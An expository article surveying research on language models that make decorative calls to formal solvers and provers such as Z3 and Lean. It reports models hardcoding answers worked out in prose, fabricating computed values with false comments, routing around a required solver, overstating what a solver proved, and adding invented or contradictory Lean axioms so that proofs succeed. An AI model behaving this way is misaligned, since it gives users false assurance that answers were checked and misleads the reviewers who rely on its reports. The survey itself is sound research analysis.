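# Decorative use of formal solvers and provers by language models

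## How models hand problems to formal tools, and when a call is decorative

A language model answers a question by generating text, which does not guarantee that the answer follows from the facts in the question. Formal tools give that guarantee, but only for problems written in a logical language with fixed rules. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to combine the two by having a model translate the question and a formal tool do the deduction or search. The user then gets the result in ordinary language. A *decorative call* is a call to a formal tool, real or merely claimed, whose result is irrelevant to the question or does not support the answer given. The user still reads that a solver or a proof supports the answer.

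### What the tools compute

A *solver* takes a set of formal constraints and checks whether any values satisfy all of them. The main example is Z3, which Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner of Microsoft introduced in 2008. Z3 is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which means it handles integers, real numbers, arrays and strings as well as the true-or-false variables of the classical satisfiability problem. It returns one of three results. *Sat* means that the constraints have a solution, and the solver supplies one, called a satisfying assignment. *Unsat* means that no solution exists. *Unknown* means that the solver stopped without determining whether a solution exists, for instance because time ran out.

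Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, use a toy problem small enough to check by hand. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann is somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. A faithful formalization, one that keeps the meaning of the problem, takes a few lines in Z3's Python interface:

```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")    # the chair of each person
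s = Solver()
for chair in (ann, bob, cy):
    s.add(chair >= 1, chair <= 3)    # the chairs are 1 to 3
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))        # one person per chair
s.add(ann < bob)                     # Ann is left of Bob
s.add(cy != 1)                       # Cy is not in chair 1
print(s.check())                     # sat
print(s.model())                     # one valid seating
```

Three people can sit in six orders. Ann is left of Bob in three of them, and the rule about Cy eliminates one of those, leaving Ann-Bob-Cy and Ann-Cy-Bob. Z3 prints one of the two. To get the other, the programmer adds a constraint that excludes the first and runs the solver again. A third run, with both excluded, returns unsat, which proves there are no others.

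Many questions ask whether a claim *must* hold. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, define the task as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. With a solver the test takes two runs. The premises alone must come out sat. The premises together with the negation of the claim must come out unsat, because then no situation exists in which the premises hold and the claim fails. Add `ann != 1` to the program above and Z3 returns unsat, so Ann must sit in chair 1. Add `bob != 3` instead and it returns sat, with Bob in chair 2, so Bob need not sit in chair 3. (Adding `bob == 3` also gives sat, but this shows only that Bob *can* sit there.)

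The run on the premises alone is easy to skip, but it catches premises that contradict each other. Suppose a programmer also adds `bob < ann` by mistake. The constraints are now contradictory, so every further run returns unsat, and the test seems to prove any claim, including that Cy sits in chair 1. Logicians call such a result vacuous because it holds for a trivial reason unrelated to the claim.

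A *proof assistant* such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, written by a person or a model, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions. In Lean, the claim about Ann would be that for any three different whole numbers from 1 to 3, if the first is smaller than the second and the third is not 1, then the first is 1. Nothing in Lean ties those numbers to people or chairs; whoever wrote the theorem supplies that link. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that accepts a file as verified only if Lean processes every required declaration, no proof obligation stays open, and the file contains no bypasses such as `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. Error messages and library searches may guide the model, but they never count as evidence for acceptance.

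### The systems of 2022 and 2023

The early systems differed mainly in how much work they left to the model. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short Python program for each word problem and let the Python interpreter compute the result. Their prompt examples contained programs without final answers, so the model had no pattern to follow for stating an answer itself. The usual alternative was chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step in prose before answering. On school problems with some numbers replaced by much larger ones, *PAL* scored roughly 40 points higher than chain of thought. Gao and colleagues then compared the prose reasoning for small and large numbers and found it nearly identical in 16 of 25 cases. The models had mostly understood the problems but got the arithmetic wrong, and *PAL* leaves the arithmetic to the interpreter.

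In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues addressed explanation as well as accuracy, because a chain of thought may look sensible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In their system, the model writes a chain that mixes comments with code, and a deterministic program executes the code to get the answer. The chain is therefore, by construction, a faithful account of where the answer came from, though they acknowledged that the translation from question to code "is still opaque". To measure what the tool contributed, they had the model predict the result of its own code instead of executing it. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on a set of school mathematics problems but rose by 2.9 points on a household robot task, probably because each action in the answer already corresponded to one step in the chain and the planner had little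 left to do.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to logic puzzles and law school admission questions, with a choice of four tools, including Z3. A model formulates the problem, a tool solves it, and an interpreter, either a set of rules or another model, translates the result into words. If the tool reports an error, the model uses the message to try again. Pan and colleagues promised faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". They noted that error messages help a model produce code that runs, but that the code may still describe the wrong problem.

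*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains probably the most useful control experiment of the period. Models translated premises and conclusions into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some objects. The theorem prover Prover9 then returned True, False or Uncertain, and a majority vote over ten translations decided the answer. In the control, the model wrote the same kind of formulas but gave the verdict itself. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, the small model StarCoder+ scored 56.0% with the prover and 41.8% with chain of thought. With formulas and no prover, it did no better than always guessing the most common label, so for this model at least, the formulas helped only when something executed them.

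In *PAL*, the model writes a Python program, so it still has to plan the order of the computation. *SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) moved that planning to the solver. The model only states the constraints, as in the seating program, and Z3 works out how to meet them. On arithmetic problems that need systems of equations, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary programs to 69.4%. Unlike an interpreter, the solver can also flag contradictory constraints as unsatisfiable and questions with several possible answers as ambiguous, which lets the system decline to answer. In the seating problem, it would flag "Where does Bob sit?" as ambiguous, but not "Where does Ann sit?" *SATLM* guarantees correctness only with respect to the parsed specification, the same condition that Pan and colleagues attached to their promise, so the guarantee does not cover errors in the translation.

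### Solver calls in 2026

Stronger models have weakened the original case for solvers, at least on older tests. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared chain of thought with solver pipelines on leading models of 2025. Adding a solver typically raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on standard benchmarks, but it still helped with long deductions. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver pipelines kept 76.7% of their accuracy, compared with 62.2% for chain of thought. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on scheduling and logic problems, which they either answered directly or wrote programs to solve. Writing programs gave worse results than answering directly in roughly two thirds of the 24 combinations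 of model and dataset.

On the harder combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026), however, Claude 4.6 Sonnet went from 18.5% correct to 70.5% once it could run Python in a sandbox, which gave it access to solvers. A solver call can therefore add about fifty points or almost nothing, depending on the problem, so the presence of a call is poor evidence of how much it helped.

Early pipelines ran one program once, or a few times after errors, but a model now often works as an agent that calls the tool repeatedly and reads each result. The agent in *Sequent-Prover* (2026) sends code to Z3 and reads the output, and can repeat this for up to ten rounds before it writes a final answer in free text. *SCOPE* (2026) integrates the tool more tightly by making each step of a proof depend on the state that the tool returned after the previous step. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local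 Small Language Models* (2026) uses formal tools with small models that run on a user's own computer. It restricts the models to a narrow formal language so that a reviewer can trace an answer to the translation or to the search. It also warns that with a poor translation the solver "may make the answer look more rigorous without making it more correct".

### Four steps from question to answer

In all these systems, a question passes through four steps. The model first writes a *reasoning trace*, the natural-language text that comes before the program or the answer. It then writes a formal program or statement, which a tool runs or checks. Finally, the model or a script turns the result into the answer the user reads. The connection to the tool can break at any step.

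A *formalizer* is a model whose job is to translate the problem and leave the solving to a tool. In its trace, it should decide how to encode the problem, such as whether "left of" means "immediately left of", but often it also tries out seatings. Amonkar and Mohan's group call this solver-like behavior and found it in 85% of the traces they labelled. Solving in prose does no harm by itself. The call becomes decorative if the model settles on the seating Ann, Bob, Cy in the trace and then reports it whatever Z3 returns.

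The program can lose the question altogether. Take this one:

```python
s = Solver()
s.add(ann == 1, bob == 2, cy == 3)
print(s.check())    # sat
print(s.model())    # ann = 1, bob = 2, cy = 3
```

Z3 runs and returns sat, and the seating is valid. But the program contains neither of the seating rules, so it would also return sat for Cy, Bob, Ann. The seating is an *inherited answer*, which the program takes from the trace without computing anything. The equivalent in Lean is choosing axioms or a statement that make the proof easy, which researchers call formalization gaming.

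Sometimes an answer is credited to a solver that never ran. Pan and colleagues fell back on chain of thought whenever a program would not execute, and they reported this openly. With GPT-4 on the law school questions, only 32.6% of the programs ran, so about two thirds of the answers credited to the solver pipeline came from chain of thought. The pipeline scored 43% on all of those questions and 60% on the ones Z3 handled. A user who sees only the final letter, A to E, can't tell whether it came from Z3 or from chain of thought.

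The last step is *narration*, in which the model puts the tool's verdict into words. Suppose Z3 returns sat with the seating Ann, Bob, Cy, and the model writes that Z3 has proved that Bob sits in chair 2. The run showed only that Bob can sit there, not that he must. In a worse case, scope laundering, the model presents its own informal judgment as the solver's result, although running the solver gives a different one. Software labels can also mislead. *Sequent-Prover* marks a problem as "verified" when the agent stops and gives an answer before the round limit, and treats the mark as a sign of commitment, not correctness. Someone who saw the word in a log would probably think the answer had been checked.

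### Honest errors, redundant calls and empty ones

A faulty or superfluous call is not necessarily decorative. Suppose the model reads "left of" as "immediately left of" and writes `ann == bob - 1`. Only the order Ann, Bob, Cy remains, and the two-run test wrongly confirms that Bob must sit in chair 2. This is a translation error, but the call is not decorative, because the solver did the reasoning and its run produced the answer. Correcting that one line would change the answer. Such errors are common. In their 2025 comparison, Amonkar and colleagues examined failed programs by hand and found that most had a wrongly written constraint, such as a meeting time of 9:16 where the problem had 9:18.

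Translation errors can also make a claim harder or easier to prove. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a *person* who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The model never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 returned Uncertain. Leaving out a premise can only make claims harder to prove, which fits their finding that *LINC* answered True or False less often than chain of thought did, but was right more often when it did. Adding a premise, or making one too strong, is more dangerous because it can make false claims provable. The program alone doesn't show whether a model added an assumption carelessly or to make the proof succeed.

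A call is redundant when the model has already found the seating Ann, Bob, Cy in its trace but still writes the full faithful program, and Z3 finds the seating again. The work in the trace was unnecessary, but the call still supports the answer, because Z3's result would probably have differed from a wrong seating in the trace. The call also supports the answer if the model adds `ann == 1, bob == 2, cy == 3` to the *faithful* program. Z3 then has nothing to search for, but it checks the proposed seating against every rule and returns unsat if the seating is illegal. The line that made the short program worthless is harmless here because the rules are still in place.

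A workable test is whether the run could have come out differently if the answer had been wrong. The redundant call passes this test, but the short program with its three fixed chairs would have given the same result either way, so that call supports nothing. The honest error falls in between, because the run would have exposed most wrong answers but not the one that the mistranslated line produces. The test also depends on what the user asked. Checking one seating against the rules supports an answer to "Can they sit in this order?" but not to "Must they?"

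Many real calls support only part of an answer. Lyu and colleagues asked a model whether a pear would sink in water. The model wrote the densities of pears and water from memory into a program in the logic language Datalog, which compared them. The run supports the comparison but not the densities. In another case, the model correctly answered "True" when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning listed Afghanistan and India among the countries in Pakistan. The program ran as written, but the answer was right only by chance.

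## Solving in prose first and writing the answer into the program

A formalizer that has already found a seating in its reasoning trace may write a full search, a search with some chairs already filled in, or a single line that prints the seating. Amonkar and colleagues came across this in 2025 while checking whether formalizing saves reasoning effort. In 2026 they published a study devoted to it, covering 2,000 traces and programs.

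### The first observation

Formalizing ought to need much less reasoning than solving, because the text that states a problem grows roughly in line with the number of unknowns and their possible values, while the number of candidate solutions grows exponentially. In the 2025 study, models usually wrote fewer reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) as formalizers than as solvers, but their accuracy fell steeply as problems got bigger. With plain Python programs, accuracy on the most constrained fifth of the problems was less than half of that on the least constrained fifth in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

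Amonkar and colleagues then labelled 160 traces by hand, ten for each combination of two models, four datasets and two languages. Some traces dealt mainly with the code. In others, the model tried to solve the problem itself but still wrote a program with constraints and a search. In the worst traces, which they called spurious, the model solved the problem and put the answer into a program with no constraints or search. Fewer than 75% of the traces from Qwen3, and fewer than half of those from DeepSeek-R1, dealt mainly with code. Traces with solver-like reasoning were more than 1.5 times as long as those without it. The group attributes this reasoning to training, because developers train reasoning models to reason towards a solution and the models continue to do so when the task is only to translate.

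One example, a program written by OpenAI's o3-mini, plans a 16-day trip to Bucharest, Lyon and Porto. It begins like a real formalization, with variables for the length of the trip and the days in each city. In a long series of comments, the model then works out that the flights must fall on days 7 and 13. The last lines build the itinerary from fixed text: days 1 to 7 in Bucharest, 7 to 13 in Lyon, 13 to 16 in Porto. The itinerary fits the request, but none of the variables affects it. Changing the variable for Lyon from seven days to five would not change the output.

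The study gave each trace a single label. The labels don't show how much of a trace went into solving the problem, or how often a program took only part of its answer from the trace. Ten traces per combination are also too few to compare languages or datasets. The 2026 study addressed both problems.

### How the 2026 study measured solving

Amonkar and colleagues tested three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. They needed complete reasoning traces, so they could not use closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, whose developers release at most a summary. The leading closed models may behave differently.

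The models received 100 problems from each of four datasets. In Calendar Scheduling, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone. In Meeting Planning, it must plan a route through a city to meet as many friends as possible, given travel times and each friend's availability. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. In BlocksWorld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. All four are constraint satisfaction problems, like the seating puzzle but larger. Results may differ for theorem proving and optimization.

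The models had to formalize problems in Python, using only its standard library, and in a declarative language, where the program states what a solution is and a separate tool finds one. The declarative language was PDDL, which is designed for planning problems, for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the other datasets. GPT-OSS and Qwen used both languages on every dataset, but DeepSeek used only one per dataset because the model behind its public interface changed between runs. This produced 2,000 traces, each followed by a program. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to write a program that solves the problem "directly rather than solving it yourself in prose", so any solving in those traces went against the instruction.

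The group counted text as solver-like if it assigned, tested or ruled out values of the unknowns, as in "Cy can't have chair 1, so try chair 2". Restating the rules and planning the code did not count. Interpreting a rule counted only if the model chose a reading by solving the puzzle under each one.

A trace by GPT-OSS shows the difference between interpreting a problem and solving it. The task was to schedule a half-hour meeting on Monday for Emily, Melissa and Frank, and Frank did not want to meet after 9:30. The model first reasoned about what "after 9:30" meant, which is interpretation. It then went through the calendars and found that only 9:00 to 9:30 was free for everyone, which is solving. Finally, it planned the code. The program contained all the busy times, tried each possible starting minute and found 9:00 again. Solver-like paragraphs made up 28% of the trace.

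No script can make this distinction, and the traces were too long for people to read in full, so the group used another language model, Gemma 4 31B, as a judge. The judge labelled the paragraphs, extracted any complete answer from the solver-like ones and compared the program with the trace. Scripts then checked whether the extracted answer was correct and whether the program printed the same answer. The group split the traces into pieces of at most 2,000 tokens because, in a pilot with 6,000-token pieces, 83% of the judge's responses got stuck in a loop.

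A human annotator labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 103 of them, or 94%. The judge also identified 38 of the 41 paragraphs that the annotator considered solver-like. The evidence for the program labels, and therefore for the counts of program types, is weaker. The judge matched the reference labels for 57 of 60 programs, but a second model had written 20 of those labels, and for the other 40 the annotator saw the judge's reasoning first. One member of the research team did all the human labelling.

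### How much solving the traces contain

The judge found solver-like text in 85% of the traces, and this text accounted for 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 71% of the traces it made up at least a tenth of the tokens, and in 77% the solver-like paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. DeepSeek wrote an average of 6,123 solver-like tokens per trace, Qwen 3,788 and GPT-OSS 575. But GPT-OSS wrote much shorter traces, so its share of solver-like tokens was the highest, at about 30%.

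On two datasets, the number of solver-like tokens per trace grew with problem size. It rose from 3,873 on the smallest third of Meeting Planning problems to 10,971 on the largest third. On ZebraLogic it rose from 532 to 4,148, although not for GPT-OSS. A solver should save the most work on large problems, but these models did more of that work themselves. The number did not grow with problem size on Calendar Scheduling or BlocksWorld.

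Most of this effort was redundant. When the trace contained a complete answer and the program searched for one independently, the program printed exactly the same answer in 1,027 of 1,174 cases, or 88%.

Solving the problem in the reasoning trace had no detectable overall effect on accuracy. Harder problems lead to both more solving and more mistakes, so Amonkar and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem. When the solver-like share of the trace was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a correct program was 0.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval -1.1 to +2.2). Only BlocksWorld showed a clear effect, of +4.7 points.

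Programs from traces with no solving were 9 points less accurate than the others, mainly because 25% of them crashed, compared with 12% of the others. Working through a problem may therefore help a model write code that runs. However, this comparison is observational, and prompt changes that reduced or nearly eliminated solving did not lower accuracy.

### Why the language matters

A Z3 program only has to state the rules, but a plain Python program also has to contain the search. For three people, a loop over the six possible orders is enough. In Meeting Planning, the program must choose which friends to visit and in what order, add up travel and waiting times, and keep the best schedule. While working out how to code that search, the model can easily start looking for a route itself.

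The measurements fit this explanation. On the same Meeting Planning problems, the solver-like share of the trace was 20 percentage points higher in Python than in Z3. The difference was only 6 points on Calendar Scheduling, where the search is trivial, and 3 points on ZebraLogic, where a Python program can run through permutations. With Z3, the share was 18% to 19% on all three datasets. With Python, it reached 38% on Meeting Planning but stayed between 19% and 25% on the others.

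For BlocksWorld, the solver-like share was 16 points higher with Python than with PDDL, but the prompts were less comparable than in the comparisons with Z3. The PDDL prompt included a file with the starting and goal positions already formalized, which may have left less to reason about. However, it lacked an instruction to avoid solving in prose, which should have made the gap smaller. Language, dataset and model together explained only 27% of the variation in the solver-like share, and language contributed the most.

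Many programs also go wrong in the design of the search, even when the model has no particular answer to copy. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write programs for 100 combinatorial problems. Each program had to work for many versions of its problem (4,577 across all 100) and received each version's numbers only when it ran. The models wrote in plain Python, Python with the constraint solver OR-Tools, or the declarative language MiniZinc with the same solver.

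Solutions in the right format were more likely to be right when they came from a solver-backed program. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a checker accepted 61% of such solutions from plain Python programs, 84% from programs using OR-Tools and 89% from those using MiniZinc. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 81%, 89% and 92%.

However, a model's programs are more likely to fail in a less familiar language. Many MiniZinc programs returned nothing usable, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 52% of the instances with MiniZinc, compared with 63% in plain Python and 70% with OR-Tools. Amonkar and colleagues found a similar problem with Z3, where 71 of Qwen's 100 programs for Meeting Planning produced no output. Most of Qwen's failed Z3 programs called functions that Z3 doesn't have.

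A program can import a solver and still get answers another way. Wang and colleagues had to forbid a workaround in which models wrapped the OR-Tools call in code that sent hard instances to a hand-written Python search. In the 2026 study of formalizers, at most 5% of the programs in any run were counted as being in the wrong language, a category that included Z3 programs that never called the solver.

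### Four types of program

Amonkar and colleagues sort programs by how much of the answer they take from the trace. Suppose a model has settled on the order Ann, Cy, Bob in its trace, so that Ann has chair 1, Bob chair 3 and Cy chair 2. It could then write any of these four searches or print statements in plain Python, where each result lists the chairs of Ann, Bob and Cy:

```python
from itertools import permutations

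def ok(ann, bob, cy):                  # the two seating rules
    return ann < bob and cy != 1

# Independent: try the orders until one obeys the rules
print(next(p for p in permutations([1, 2, 3]) if ok(*p)))   # (1, 2, 3)

# Steered: the same search, but it tries the trace's seating first
print(next(p for p in permutations([1, 3, 2]) if ok(*p)))   # (1, 3, 2)

# Partly fixed: Bob's chair comes from the trace
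print(next((a, 3, c) for a, c in permutations([1, 2])
           if ok(a, 3, c)))                                 # (1, 3, 2)

# Hardcoded: no rules and no search
print((1, 3, 2))                                            # (1, 3, 2)
```

An *independent* program searches under all the constraints and uses nothing from the trace. Here it happens to find the other valid seating. A *steered* program also searches under all the constraints, but the model has chosen the search order, objective or tie-breaking rule so that the search returns the trace's answer. A *partly fixed* program computes an answer, but the model has written some of its own decisions into the code. A *hardcoded* program prints an answer without computing it.

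Three real cases from Meeting Planning are similar, and in each the program printed a correct answer. In one trace, GPT-OSS worked out that a visitor should leave Nob Hill at 10:58 to meet Robert at the Presidio at 11:15, then wrote a program that prints that schedule as four fixed sentences. In another, the model decided that the visitor should go straight to Barbara and stay for an hour. Its program adds up the travel and meeting times but considers no other schedule. Qwen's program for a meeting with Daniel searches all departure and meeting times, but its tie-breaking rule returns the schedule Qwen had already written down.

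Only decisions that required solving count as inherited. If the problem included the condition that Bob must have chair 3, a line assigning it to him would be part of the translation. Writing part of the solution into the program can even be necessary, because some BlocksWorld problems have numerical constraints that PDDL cannot express. The model then has to work out the consequences of those constraints in the trace and write them into the program.

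A program with part of the answer written into it can still support that answer, as the seating program does by checking both rules. Fixing part of the answer is riskier when the task is to find the best solution. In Meeting Planning, a program that considers only one order of visiting friends can compute every arrival time correctly and still miss an order that allows one more visit.

### How often programs inherit answers

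Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (about 9%) took something from the trace: 47 were hardcoded, 88 were partly fixed and 28 were steered. The partly fixed programs came mostly from BlocksWorld, Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic. Most of the steered programs were Python programs for Meeting Planning that tried the friends in the order the model had already chosen.

Hardcoding was much more concentrated. All 47 hardcoded programs were Python programs written by GPT-OSS, 40 for Meeting Planning and 7 for BlocksWorld. The overall hardcoding rate was 2.6%, but 43% of GPT-OSS's Python programs for Meeting Planning that ran (40 of 93) were hardcoded and computed nothing. Another 11 were partly fixed. When GPT-OSS formalized the same problems in Z3, it hardcoded none, although 14 programs were partly fixed.

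These counts depend on the judge's labels, some of which are wrong. Six of the 163 programs came from traces in which the judge had found no solver-like text, a combination that the definitions rule out. Missed cases are harder to estimate. In the one check for them, the annotator read ten programs labelled independent and agreed with every label. But if the judge had missed inheritance in 5% of the 1,628 programs it labelled independent, there would be about 80 more cases, and a sample of ten could easily include none of them. The counts also exclude the 209 programs that failed to run or printed nothing.

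### What happens when the trace is wrong

Suppose the model mistakenly settles on the order Cy, Ann, Bob, which puts Cy in the forbidden chair 1. The hardcoded program prints this illegal seating. The steered program tries it first, rejects it and goes on to find a legal one. The mistake doesn't affect the independent program. A partly fixed program can still find a legal seating if the model's code fixes Bob in chair 3, but not if it fixes Cy in chair 1.

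Amonkar and colleagues compared programs whose traces contained a complete but wrong answer:

| Type of program | Programs that ran | Programs with a wrong answer in the trace | Of these, programs with correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 84 | 27 |

The results match the pattern of the seating example, though only two steered programs had a wrong answer in the trace. Of the 47 hardcoded programs, all 19 with a wrong trace answer failed and all 26 with a right one passed. The scripts could not check the trace answer for the other two. A hardcoded program is exactly as reliable as the reasoning in the trace, so running it does not make the answer more reliable.

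Scoring a program's output does not show whether the model solved the problem in prose first and hardcoded the answer. When the trace contained a right answer, programs of all four types were correct at least 93% of the time, so a correct output does not show whether the program searched for the answer or just printed it. A wrong output does not identify hardcoding either, because many independent programs also fail. On Meeting Planning in Python, GPT-OSS did not try to program the search in 40 of the 100 cases. Its overall score was 66%, and someone who saw only that score would probably conclude that the model can usually program this kind of search.

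On average, programs that inherited something from the trace were no less accurate than the others, because the models usually solved these problems correctly in prose. Of the complete trace answers that the scripts could check, 2% of DeepSeek's, 11% of Qwen's and 13% of GPT-OSS's were wrong. On harder problems, where more of the trace answers are wrong, inheriting from the trace should reduce accuracy more.

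Of the 84 independent programs whose trace had a wrong answer, only 32% gave a correct one. Another 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, although the judge found nothing in the code that came from it. The most likely explanation is that the model misread the problem the same way both times. If it takes "left of" to mean "right of", for example, both its prose and its program will put Bob in chair 1. Amonkar and colleagues add that the judge may have missed subtler ways the code drew on the trace. In either case, agreement between the trace and an independent program is weaker evidence than agreement between two solutions that start from separate readings of the problem.

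The rate of recovery is uncertain. In Meeting Planning, the judge sometimes combined two tentative schedules from the trace into one answer, which could make a sound trace look wrong. A few of the 27 recoveries may therefore be programs whose traces already had the right answer. Many of the errors also came from BlocksWorld, where, in Python, 29 of the 99 plans that the scripts could check in Qwen's traces were wrong. The 32% applies to this mix of tasks and would probably differ for another.

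### Hardcoded answers in other studies

Other researchers have found much higher rates of hardcoding, mostly with weaker models and without a solver. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer each question by writing a Python program. On tasks that suit an algorithm, more than half of Gemini-2.0-Flash's programs were trivial, with the return value written into the code. The researchers attribute this to the setup, which doesn't specify how a correct program should behave, so the model can answer the question directly and wrap the answer in code.

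In one example, the question is how many large objects in a picture are in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program starts by setting two counts to zero. The model then reasons about the picture in comments and sets the counts to 2 and 1. The program outputs 3, but the right answer is 1. The reasoning is all in the comments, and Python at most adds the two counts.

The share of non-trivial programs varied widely between tasks. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, it was 98% for counting objects, 74% for logic grid puzzles, and 2% for completing a sequence of brackets. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 93%, 63% and 9%. This suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model.

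Stein and colleagues also used a system that detected trivial programs and requested new ones. On 1,138 problems where the new program no longer had a hardcoded answer, accuracy rose by only 5.2 points, compared with 20 points where the system had fixed a syntax error. This fits the finding that writing a precomputed answer into the program lowers accuracy only slightly on average, so developers who look only at accuracy have little reason to notice the practice.

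In mathematics, models often alternate between prose and code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes two ways in which the code loses its purpose. The model may finish the derivation in prose and run code only to confirm the answer, or it may make an arithmetic mistake in prose and copy the wrong number into the next piece of code as a constant. In the second case, the interpreter computes correctly from that number and raises no error, but the final answer is wrong. In the terms of the seating example, such a program is partly fixed. A confirming run is less harmful if it tests the answer against the problem, since it could then expose a mistake.

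Stronger models seem to invent results less often on ordinary calculations. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) required models to answer 436 problems by writing a Python function, and graded the value it returned. They found few fabricated calculations, all by smaller models. They warn that grading only the answers would count these as ordinary errors.

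Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, asked three small models to write Java code for 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Although the prompts forbade inserting known answers, 2,913 of the 7,593 resulting methods (38%) made no attempt to compute the value they returned. The rate ranged from 4.7% to 87.0%, depending on the model, the coding tool and the prompt. For every combination of model and tool, it was lower when the prompt asked for a separate file for each problem than when it asked for a hundred solutions in one file. Adikari and Herath ran each condition only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

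These values may not have come from reasoning. Of the 1,843 constants that the researchers could compare with a published answer, only 5% matched. The share was 44% for the first hundred problems, whose solutions are widely available online, and 0.1% from problem 401 onwards. The models apparently recalled an answer when they could and otherwise made one up. GPT-OSS, by contrast, had worked out its hardcoded schedules in the trace, and more than half of those that the scripts could check were right.

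A search for constants would also miss the largest group of invented answers. Under one condition, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that ignored the content of each problem and computed an answer from the problem's number, using a fixed series of multiplications and bit operations. The routine was used on 792 problems and returned a different, plausible-looking number for each, all of them wrong. In 18 other cases, the code included a false comment that the program had computed a value, which a reviewer is more likely to accept than a bare number.

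## Axioms and statements that make the proof easy

A reader who opens a hardcoded program can usually see that it computes nothing. A result from a proof assistant such as Lean can be just as empty even when every step of the proof is valid, because Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms but doesn't check whether the axioms match the English question.

Mathematics offers some protection, because a model that writes a theorem about prime numbers normally uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which many people have reviewed. No such library exists for a puzzle about people in chairs, so the model has to declare the people and their relations itself and state every premise as an axiom.

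Suppose the text says that Ann sits somewhere to the left of Bob, and that everyone who sits next to Bob can hear him. Does it follow that Ann can hear Bob? It doesn't, because there may be a chair between them, so the right answer is Uncertain. A faithful version in Lean looks like this:

```lean
axiom Person : Type
axiom ann : Person
axiom bob : Person
axiom LeftOf : Person → Person → Prop
axiom NextTo : Person → Person → Prop
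axiom Hears  : Person → Person → Prop

axiom p1 : LeftOf ann bob                    -- Ann is left of Bob
axiom p2 : ∀ x, NextTo x bob → Hears x bob   -- neighbors hear Bob

theorem goal : Hears ann bob := sorry        -- no proof exists
```

Any one of the following lines makes the theorem provable. The comment on the right gives the complete proof.

```lean
-- Conclusion stated as an axiom
axiom h1 : Hears ann bob            -- h1
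-- Invented premise
axiom h2 : NextTo ann bob           -- p2 ann h2
-- Contradictory premises
axiom h3 : ¬ LeftOf ann bob         -- absurd p1 h3
-- Dropped condition (replaces p2)
axiom p2' : ∀ x, Hears x bob        -- p2' ann
-- Changed predicate (replaces p1)
axiom p1' : NextTo ann bob          -- p2 ann p1'
```

`h3` introduces a contradiction, and Lean's `absurd` derives any claim from a contradiction, so Lean would also accept a proof that Ann can't hear Bob. Dropping a condition from a premise makes the proof easier because it strengthens the premise, but leaving out a whole premise, as in the *Walden* example, does not.

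The lines `h1`, `h2` and `h3` are additions, so a reviewer who finds three factual axioms for two premises has a reason to look closer. The replacements `p1'` and `p2'` are harder to spot because they leave the number of axioms unchanged.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut's *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) groups such errors into fabrication, contradiction, omission and mistranslation. Mistranslation covers wrong predicates, wrong quantifiers, reversed implications and swapped arguments. The paper calls an error formalization gaming when it lets Lean accept a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed.

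This definition depends on the outcome, not on intent. A model that mistakenly reads "left of" as "next to" is gaming if the error makes the theorem provable, while a mistranslation that blocks the proof doesn't count, whatever caused it. This makes gaming easier to measure because nobody has to guess what a model was trying to do. But the word "gaming" suggests a motive, and a count based on outcomes can't establish one. The definition also assumes that people agree on what a faithful translation would be, and in one of the study's main cases the right translation is debatable.

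### The experiment

Kim and colleagues used 303 problems: 203 from FOLIO, where the answer is True, False or Uncertain, and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, which has multi-step questions with yes-or-no answers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 worked on every problem three times in each setup. If Lean reported an error, the model could revise its code, up to three attempts.

In *unified generation*, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one pass, under three conditions:

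- **Baseline:** the model chose its own answer, and the prompt contained worked examples of True, False and Uncertain.
- **Directed:** the model had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with True as the target and once with False.
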